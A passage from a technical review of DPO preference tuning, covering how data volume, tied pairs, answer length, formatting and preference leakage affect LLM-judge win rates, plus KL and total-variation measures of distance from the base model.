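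Bernardelle and Demartini also conclude that conversational prompts work especially well, because training on Capybara produced similar gains with less data. But Capybara's average lead over the Orca pairs is only 1 point, and showing that the type of prompt matters would require comparing datasets of equal size.

The pool's advantage may come from the model learning something different from each dataset. The three separate averages sum to 16.5 points, close to the pool's 15.35, though gains from separate training runs need not be additive. The paper gives no β, learning rate or number of passes over the data, so differences in training could also have contributed.

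### Removing pairs at random and by choice

Removing pairs at random tests the effect of volume more directly, because it leaves the mixture about the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with five models in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained each model with SFT, then ran DPO on all of their UltraFeedback training pairs, a random subset, or a subset of the same size selected for its value. The table gives the win rates over the SFT model on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length.

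| Model | Share of pairs kept | All pairs | Random subset | Selected subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 63.9% | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 76.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 56% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 85.2% |

Across these five models and four sets of test prompts, removing 36% to 48% of the pairs at random lowered the win rate by less than half a point on average. The random subset gave a higher win rate than the full data in 11 of the 20 cases. Llama was the exception, with slightly lower win rates on all four test sets.

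The choice of which pairs to train on made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues measured each pair's influence, meaning how closely the weight change it would cause matches the average change from a separate validation set. They then sorted 5,000 pairs by influence and continued training separately on the bottom, middle and top thirds.

- Low-influence pairs made the model worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones in held-out data.
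- High-influence pairs helped at first, but later overfitted the model to a narrow group of pairs.
- Medium-influence pairs gave steady improvement.

Measuring influence exactly for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated it in two faster ways, which together took about five minutes. One compares the pair's loss under the current model with its loss under a model trained on the validation set. The other uses the gap between the two log ratios in the DPO loss. They kept only pairs with mid-range values on both measures.

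The selected subset had an advantage over the others because the selection used a validation set of additional preference pairs. Models trained only on the discarded pairs still beat their SFT versions on AlpacaEval, with win rates of 61% for Llama and 58% for Qwen. The discarded pairs were much less useful than the selected ones, though part of the gap may be because there were fewer discarded pairs.

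A preference pair's value also depends on the model. The pairs that Zhang and colleagues selected overlapped more between Pythia models than between models from different families. A data curve measured on OpenHermes may therefore not apply to another base model, even with the same pairs.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) also reports that adding preference data had little effect. Increasing the number of DPO pairs from 5,000 to 15,000 and then 20,000 changed each of three instruction-following scores by less than 1 point. The extra pairs came from sampling more answers, so the result does not show what more varied prompts would do. None of these experiments tested sets of only a few hundred pairs, where extra data might matter more.

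### Why more of the same data may not help

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that helps explain why more pairs of the same kind can have little effect. If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are independent of each other, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

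Here ∝ means "proportional to", π_w is the probability of an answer among the preferred answers to a prompt, and π_l is its probability among the rejected ones. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so adding pairs of the same kind does not change this target, though it can help training get closer to it.

Suppose detailed answers make up 60% of the preferred answers and 40% of the rejected ones, and the reference model gives a detailed answer 20% of the time. DPO would raise that rate to 36% with β at 1, to 56% with β at 0.5, and to more than 99% with β at 0.1. These targets are the same for 1,000 pairs as for 100,000.

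The formula also suggests that the quality of the preferred answers limits how good the tuned model can become. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the target is exactly the distribution of preferred answers. Pan and colleagues tested this by changing one side of the pairs at a time. Better preferred answers consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. When they kept the quality gap fixed, pairs with better answers overall still gave better results.

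Extra data can help if its preferred answers are better or if it covers requests that the earlier data did not. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer never appears in a comparison. The proof treats each answer separately, but a real language model uses the same weights for every answer, so training on one can change the probability of another.

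### More answers to the same prompts

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, kept the prompts the same but sampled more answers for each. Like Meng and colleagues, they scored the answers automatically and paired the best with the worst. The number of pairs stayed the same, but the two answers in each pair became more extreme.

Increasing the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 did not reliably improve any of the four models tested. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse as the number of samples grew. Results for the base Llama model fine-tuned with SFT went up and down. One Mistral model also declined, and the other improved slightly before declining.

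To find out why, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and picked out seven, ranging from the lowest score to the highest. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible combinations of preferred and rejected answers. The best results usually came from a preferred answer about two standard deviations above the mean score and a rejected answer about two below. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this combination had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than the usual method. When the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was one above, the win rate was only 34.6%.

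Pan and colleagues' formula is consistent with both this result and their finding that rejected answers matter little, although the two seem to conflict. If the preferred and rejected answers are very similar, the ratio in the formula is close to 1 and the model has little to learn. A terrible rejected answer may only teach the model to avoid something it would almost never write. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting.

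Their solution is to use the worst of only five samples as the rejected answer and choose the preferred answer from all the samples. Results then improved steadily as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. They describe the worst of five as a good approximation of an answer two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below. Avoiding the extremes may therefore matter more than choosing a rejected answer with a precise score.

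In another comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% with 5 samples per prompt and 42.0% with 400. Using the new method with 400 samples gave 49.1%. The 48.2% figure comes from earlier work by Meng and colleagues, so some of the 6-point drop may reflect differences in how the two teams trained their models.

### Repeating prompts and repeating pairs

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, also created more pairs without adding prompts. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. In each pair, Shakespeare's lines were the preferred answer and a continuation by the model was the rejected one. They scored the model's continuations from 0 to 100 by character overlap with the original poem.

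| Preference data | Pairs | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Same sonnets as SFT | 97 | +0.19 |
| New sonnets, one rejected answer each | 65 | +0.28 |
| Same new sonnets, five rejected answers each | 325 | 0 |

With 325 pairs, the model performed best before any DPO training. Feng and Yang conclude that repeating 65 prompts pushed the model too hard towards a narrow set of examples. Every preferred answer also appeared five times per pass, and the model received five times as many updates, so the number of pairs was not the only change.

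The gains are too small to show which dataset was best. When Feng and Yang changed only the sampling seed, the same SFT model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.28, as large as the biggest gain in the table.

Their experiment on recognizing paraphrases gives clearer evidence about repeated data, although it used supervised training instead of DPO. They compared a large dataset with a small one for about the same training time, but the model saw twice as many examples with the large dataset. It is fairer to compare 2 passes over 283,000 examples with 20 passes over 28,300, since the model sees about 566,000 examples in both cases. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.2 after the 2 passes and about 82.9 after the 20, so new examples were more useful than repeated ones.

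Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found a related limit in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. Their method compares preference pairs and labels which pair shows the stronger preference. A fixed set of pairs can produce a huge number of these comparisons, but performance fell when they used too many per original pair, so they settled on two per pair.

### Adding tied pairs

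Preference datasets often contain pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. In one version of UltraFeedback, two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both score 8.5, yet one is marked as preferred. Developers often remove such pairs. The Llama 3 team, for example, discarded pairs with similar answers before running DPO.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested keeping tied pairs in the preference data. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs doubled the data from about 16,000 pairs to 32,000 for Chinese to English, and from about 800 to 1,600 for French to English.

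The extra data, which doubled the number of pairs, made DPO's translations worse at almost every distance from the reference model (the model before tuning). It also kept the tuned model closer to the reference. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in summarization, where about 15% of the pairs were ties, but the effect on distance was smaller.

The reason lies in the odds that DPO aims for. If γ is the probability that raters prefer the first answer, the ideal tuned model multiplies the reference model's odds for that answer by:

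$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.5, if raters would split 80 to 20 on a pair of responses, the tuned model should change the reference model's odds between them by a factor of 16. If raters would split 50 to 50, the tuned model should keep the reference model's odds.

A tied pair usually appears with only one label. When training starts, DPO pushes the model towards the "preferred" answer as strongly in a tied pair as in a clear one, because the strength of the push depends on the current gap between the two answers' log ratios. Over many ties, these pushes may largely cancel out, but each one adds noise.

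A different loss can avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models. For a pair marked as a tie, the new loss moves the gap between the log ratios towards zero. This let them add ties without making the results worse. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, they also report better results than ordinary DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

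In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method from the Rao–Kupper model. Their UltraFeedback training sets all had 20,000 pairs but ranged from 0% to 30% ties, so the experiment separates the effect of ties from the effect of volume. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of the tuned Mistral model's MT-Bench answers, including a second test with data from Chatbot Arena.

| Training data | DPO | TODO |
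|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 5.94 | 5.85 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 5.50 | 5.52 |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 5.71 | 5.83 |

TODO did better with ties in both datasets. Replacing clear pairs with tied ones hurt DPO when the data came from UltraFeedback but helped it when the data came from Chatbot Arena.

Differences between training runs may explain some of these results. On six standard benchmarks, the DPO-tuned Mistral model averaged 66.2% with no ties, 70.6% with 10% ties, 70.8% with 20% and 65.6% with 30%. TODO's average also fell at 30% ties, from 71.2% to 67.4%. Llama's scores on the same benchmarks barely changed with either method. Repeated runs would be needed to tell whether the share of ties caused the large changes in Mistral.

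Tied training pairs also make it harder to use tie rates to measure the effect of data volume. If a larger dataset contains more near-ties, the tuned model may stay closer to its base and tie with it more often. Researchers who plot tie rates against data volume should therefore report how many training pairs show a clear preference.

### An experiment that isolates volume

An experiment with four groups of runs could separate the effect of data volume from the effect of training steps. The sizes below are close to 20% and 100% of Bernardelle and Demartini's pool.

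| Group | Distinct prompts | Pairs per prompt | Passes | Total pairs seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13,450 | 1 | 1 | 13,450 |
| B | 13,450 | 1 | 5 | 67,250 |
| C | 13,450 | 5 | 1 | 67,250 |
| D | 67,250 | 1 | 1 | 67,250 |

Comparing A with D gives the usual effect of "more data". The other comparisons split it into three parts:

- **A to B** adds training steps but no new data.
- **B to C** replaces repeated pairs with new answers to the same prompts.
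- **C to D** replaces extra answers with new prompts.

All four groups should use the same β, batch size and mixture of prompt types, and their answers should be of similar quality. Every pair could, for example, contain the best and worst of five new samples, scored by the same reward model. Taking five pairs from a larger set of samples in group C instead would change the quality of the answers as well as their number. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five common DPO datasets and includes annotations for each sample that could help match the prompt mixtures.

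Each run should draw its own random subset, even in group D, so the full pool must contain many more than 67,250 prompts. Otherwise, the largest group would have no variation between subsets, as happened at 100% in Bernardelle and Demartini's experiment.

Three runs per group would probably be too few. If the net win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, three runs can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about ten runs per group.

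A separate test could isolate the effect of mixing datasets by training models on the same number of pairs from Capybara, Orca, UltraFeedback and a blend of all three. Each model could train on at most 6,048 pairs, because Capybara has no more. If the blend still had twice the net win rate of the best single dataset, neither the amount of data nor the number of training steps could explain its lead.

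## Length, style and shared origins as sources of wins

When more preference data raises a tuned model's win rate, its answers may have improved, or they may only have become longer, more heavily formatted or closer to the judge's preferences. Preference tuning tends to change all of these together. If two unrelated chat models each write the longer answer about half the time, a judge's bias toward length roughly cancels out. But a tuned model usually writes longer answers than its base, so the same bias raises its win rate.

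Length can also inflate human ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of models tuned on users' preferences, found that the tuned models wrote longer answers and that longer answers tended to get higher ratings. Controlling for length substantially reduced the tuned models' lead, although models tuned to individual users kept some of it.

### How tuning lengthens answers

DPO can greatly amplify a slight preference for longer answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. The preferred answers were only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summarization data, but the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β made the models' answers longer still, so β can affect the win rate through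 length alone.

The DPO loss helps explain why tuned models write longer answers. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) measured the loss on 1,000 pairs during training and found that it was larger when the preferred answer was the longer one. Training therefore concentrates on those pairs and makes long answers more likely. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a less length-sensitive version of DPO produced answers 10% to 40% shorter and performed better.

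The source of the preference labels also affects answer length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared preferences labelled by GPT-4o with preferences based on a simple rule about model size. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2 prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that methods for building preference data often promote overly long answers. The model's developers adjusted their own data to counter this.

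Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α at 0.01, a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.5 inside the brackets, so the pair starts with a lower loss and gets less weight in the gradient. At the start of training, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter gets 1.65 times as much weight as that pair.

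With this correction, models trained at β = 0.05 wrote answers about as long on average as those of ordinary DPO models trained at β = 0.5. Their win rates were still higher, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, with GPT-4 as judge. Moving further from the reference model must therefore have improved something besides length, at least in GPT-4's judgment.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

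Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length can change a win rate. They compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers on AlpacaEval. It won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length. It takes the judge's preferences on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions and fits a logistic regression with three terms:

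$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Bigl(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_o}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi \tanh\Bigl(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_o}{s}\Bigr)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_o)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigr)$$

- The subscript m stands for the model under test and o for its opponent, which is GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. θ represents each model's general strength.
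- φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts in this comparison. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of the length differences, puts them on a common scale.
- The tanh function flattens out, so each additional increase in length has less effect.
- γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, which Dubois and colleagues estimated from all the models on the leaderboard. ψ measures how much that difficulty affects each model.

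The next step is to set the length term to zero and average the predicted chance of winning over all the instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\sigma\bigl(\theta_m - \theta_o + (\psi_m - \psi_o)\,\gamma_x\bigr)\bigr]$$

Suppose two models are equally good, so the model and instruction terms are zero, and φ is 1. If one model's answer to a prompt is longer by one standard deviation, that model's predicted chance of winning is 68%, and if it is longer by two, the chance is 72%. Removing the length term returns both figures to 50%.

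The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%. It also changed the order of some models. One DPO-tuned Mistral, whose answers were 28% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were much shorter, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with a P value of 0.07, the improvement could be due to chance.

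A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a much better result at equal length. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this trick raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a weak penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the figure to 12.2%.

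This penalty can be a problem when the opponent is the base model. If tuning makes every answer longer by about the same amount, the length term hardly varies between prompts, so the regression cannot separate the effects of length and model. The penalty then shifts most of the shared effect to the model term, and the corrected win rate can still be inflated by length. Asking each model for both short and long answers would vary the length term enough for the regression to separate the two effects.

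### When a better answer has to be longer

The main objection to length control is that extra words can be useful. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that more informative answers are usually longer. If tuning teaches a model to include a step that its base left out, the added step makes the answer both longer and better. Controlling for length would then remove part of a real gain.

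*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) adds that many requests have no well-defined target length. It also found that length control did not fully remove the effect of length. Changing the length requested from one tuned Llama model moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had the same length is a simplification. They reply that a benchmark should not depend so heavily on whether someone asked the model for more detail, and that the corrected ranking is closer to the human one. The closer match to human rankings is the weaker argument, because people also tend to favour longer answers.

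Reporting both win rates is therefore safest. The difference between them estimates how much of the result is associated with length. Some of that share may be deserved, and finding out how much requires checking whether the extra text contains anything useful.

### Tests that hold the content fixed

Judges can be tested on pairs in which only the length or formatting differs. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and 50 in which one answer used markdown and the other plain prose. A tie was the correct verdict for every pair. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer or formatted answer than the alternative, calculated in the same way as a net win rate.

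| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | +76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points | +72 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | +40 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | +68 points |
| GPT-4o | −4 points | +10 points |

Formatting had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama. With only 50 pairs, the small length scores for Claude and GPT-4o could be due to chance. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer short, leaving it incomplete, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. They could recognize missing content, but three of them also rewarded padding.

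Most LLM judges preferred markdown much more strongly than people did. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. If tuning only turned plain prose into markdown, the tuned model could have a net win rate of 76 points over its base with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, and 10 points with GPT-4o.

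Newer judges are less affected by the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Length bias is harder to test for, because a judge may favor either longer or shorter answers. CALM, the earlier benchmark they built on, padded only the worse answer, which misleads only judges that reward length. Lukassen et al. therefore added a test that pads the better answer, to detect judges that punish length.

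A judge that stops preferring the better answer once it is padded may be partly right. Both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so padding could remove its advantage. But the direction of length bias still needs to be measured for each judge, since a correction designed for a judge that favors longer answers could be wrong for one that doesn't.

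*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 known types of bias and found severe bias in most of them. Even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were susceptible to several types. Other biases are harder to anticipate, and *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for them automatically. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to include a known bias, and the judge explains any mistakes it makes. The teacher then uses these explanations to propose new biases. BiasScope keeps a new bias only if adding it to other answers raises the judge's error rate.

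The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models, including a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. Adding these biases to the wrong answers in JudgeBench raised the models' error rates by 6.9 points on average.

Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to about their original length to see how much of the effect came from length. They used RewardBench for this test because cutting JudgeBench answers could remove too much of what the judge needed. The table shows how often two judges chose the worse answer.

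| Worse answer | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten to be longer | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Rewritten to be longer, then cut | 24.6% | 29.9% |
| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten with various biases, then cut | 27.9% | 36.1% |

Shortening the answers with various biases removed about 19 of the 20 to 22 points by which they had raised error rates. Lai and colleagues conclude that length was not the key to the increase, because the shortened answers still caused slightly more errors than the originals. But the size of the drop means that either length caused most of the increase or the cuts also removed much of the biased text, and this test does not show which.

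The researchers also used BiasScope to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so 20.4% of the time. The wrong answers were only 8.4% longer than before, so length is unlikely to be the main cause. These error rates are much higher than in a typical comparison because the researchers kept only examples that Qwen3-32B had judged wrongly in both answer orders.

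### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a tuned model because the judge, or a related model, helped create its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage in their paper of the same name. The tuned model has learned features that the judge favours, while its base has not had the same training.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers then used SFT to train separate copies of two pretrained models on each set of answers. All three source models judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

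On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers beat the one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but in only 36.8% when Gemini was. Each judge favored its own student, although both judges compared the same answers. The preference leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. Here it is 18.4%, almost the same as the 18.3-point gap between the judges' win rates. When the students are evenly matched, the score can be read as that gap in percentage points.

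The next table gives the scores for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini under different conditions.

| Training method | Judge's relation to the model that supplied the data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| SFT | Data came from the judge's student, using new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| SFT | Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
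| SFT | Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| DPO | Same model | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | Same model | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The DPO row is the closest to ordinary preference tuning. Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between pairs of sampled answers. Leakage was less than a quarter of what it was with SFT, perhaps because the student learned from the judge's choices without copying its writing. The score of −4.2% without any training suggests that noise alone can shift the score by a few points, so DPO's 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2 may not be a real effect.

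A judge may favour its own student even when the score is low. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the average scores were only −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen. If GPT-4o and Llama favour similar answers, each would rate both students above an untuned base, but the gap between the two judges would be close to zero.

Judges can favour their students without recognizing them. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their source. Rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and larger on subjective tasks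 such as writing.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is a related problem. In a small test by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 45.5% with itself as judge, 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus. Mistral also gave most other models higher win rates than the other two judges did, so self-preference explains only part of the difference. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, but that agreement may not hold for a tuned model and its base, which may be much closer in quality.

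### UltraFeedback models under GPT judges

The leakage results matter for many published comparisons because GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 models are also the usual judges on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A model tuned on UltraFeedback and tested on one of these benchmarks has therefore often learned the preferences of its judge or of a closely related model.

Li and colleagues did not test DPO with a judge from the same family, but their SFT results allow a rough estimate. With SFT, switching from the same model to another in the same series reduced the leakage score from 23.6% to 8.9%. A similar proportional reduction would bring DPO's score from 5.2% to about 2%. The score combines two judges' favour towards two students, but in a comparison with the base, only one model has learned the judge's preferences. The effect would therefore be about 1 point on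 the win rate with half-credit for ties, or 2 points on the net win rate.

A bias of 2 points could not explain the 15-point average that Bernardelle and Demartini found with pooled data. It would matter more for their UltraFeedback models, which averaged 7.6 points, especially if the judge was the same model that had labelled the data. Their base model, OpenHermes, had already been trained on a lot of GPT-4's writing, but any advantage from this should largely cancel out because the tuned models inherited it.

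The effect of DPO can be much larger than this estimate. In the coding experiment by Weyssow and colleagues, nearly all of the gain disappeared when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge instead of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had rated the training data. Both judges are GPT models, so a judge from the same family as the model that rated the training data will not necessarily favour the tuned model.

UltraFeedback may also train models to favor superficial features. Lai and colleagues tuned Mistral and Llama on its pairs with DPO, then used the tuned models as judges. Mistral's error rate on RewardBench rose from 14.3% to 20.6%, and Llama's rose from 21.5% to 23.2%. When they added known biases to the rejected answers, DPO lowered the error rates to 13.3% for Mistral and 20.3% for Llama. The experiment did not test whether the tuned models' own answers became more superficial, but the models would have learned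 from the same preferences.

### Choosing a remedy

Each of the main remedies can also hide a real improvement.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it may wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on length | Wins associated with longer answers | Credit for useful detail |
| Matched lengths | Differences in length, without relying on a regression formula | Prompts on which a good answer has to be longer |
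| An unrelated judge | Favour for the taste of the model that supplied the data | Improvements that a weaker judge cannot detect |
| A panel of judges | Biases that only a minority of the judges have | Subtle differences that only the best judge notices |

Dubois and colleagues suggest adding features other than length to the regression, such as the presence of lists. The same objection applies, since a list may be the clearest way to answer a question.

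One way to match lengths is to average the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. This is risky when tuning nearly always lengthens answers. If the tuned model's answer were shorter on only 10 of 160 prompts, those 10 verdicts would count for half the result. The method was also much easier to exploit than the regression. Cutting bad answers short raised the win rate by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 points under the regression. Giving both models the same length limit avoids these problems, but tests how they write under a limit instead of how they normally write.

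The judge should come from a different family than the models that wrote or labelled the training data, but even then it may have similar preferences. Soumik found a strong preference for markdown in models from Google, Anthropic and Meta. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had 16 models continue human texts and found that most changed the style in similar directions, such as from involved to more informational writing.

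Panels of judges have the same weakness. The 2024 study *Replacing Judges with Juries* found that a varied panel of smaller models can outperform one large judge and reduce judges' favouritism toward models from their own family. But a majority vote among Soumik's five judges would still favour markdown, because four of them strongly prefer it.

Giving some judges more weight does not necessarily help. Simple averaging treats all judges as equally reliable, so Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate each judge's reliability from its comparisons, without human labels. Their method outperformed averaging on standard tests of text evaluation. However, the estimates depend heavily on how consistent a judge's preferences are. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, so it could receive a high weight.

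Telling the judge to be impartial did little to reduce preference leakage. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled pairs that included answers from GPT-4's students. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student than wrongly chose the other model. This gap was 17.8 points with no remedy, 18.3 with a warning in the prompt and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the verdicts with similar labelled examples reduced it to 7.3 points, but that requires human judgments. Zhao and colleagues found that instructions to ignore superficial features can also make a judge declare ties when one answer is better.

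Researchers can control for length and style without human labels by asking the base model for longer, well-formatted answers and having the judge compare them with the base model's ordinary answers. If the prompted answers win 60% of the time, a tuned model with similar length and formatting needs to win clearly more than 60% against the same ordinary answers to show that training achieved more than a change of prompt. Running the test with two judges, only one of them related to the source of the preference data, would also help show whether the tuned model's extra wins depend on shared origins.

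## Distance from the base measured without a judge

Length, formatting and shared origins can all sway a judge, so researchers also need measures of change that involve no judge. Preference tuning changes the probability a language model gives to each possible answer to a prompt. The size of this change depends only on the two models and the prompts. It limits how often the tuned model can win against the base model, but it cannot show whether the answers improved.

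### KL divergence and total variation

For a prompt x, the KL divergence of the tuned model from its base is:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the tuned model and its base is the log ratio h(y) from the DPO loss, averaged over answers sampled from the tuned model. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) also average the KL over prompts, and they treat a small value as a sign that the tuned model has kept most of its base's abilities.

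Total variation distance (TV) adds up the differences in probability and halves the sum:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \bigl|\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr|$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two models is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never write the same answer. It is the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any set of answers, such as all the answers that contain a list.

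Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Base | Tuned | Difference | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | −20 points | −0.153 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20% | 40% | +20 points | +0.277 |

TV is half of 0.4, or 0.2. KL is 0.124 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

KL is much more sensitive than TV to answers that the base model would almost never write. If tuning raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to 1%, TV grows by only about 0.01, but that answer contributes 0.16 nats to KL, more than the total KL in the example above.

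### Estimating KL from samples

Researchers estimate KL divergence rather than compute it exactly, because a language model has too many possible answers to list. They sample answers from the tuned model, compute each answer's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so researchers need access to these values for both models, which many commercial models do not provide.

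The estimate can be very noisy. In the three-answer example, the log ratio is −0.51, 0 or 0.69, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. An average over 100 samples has a standard error of 0.05, which is large compared with the true KL of 0.124. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the KL would take about 1,700 samples. Rare answers make this worse, since 100 samples would miss the 1% answer described above 37% of the time.

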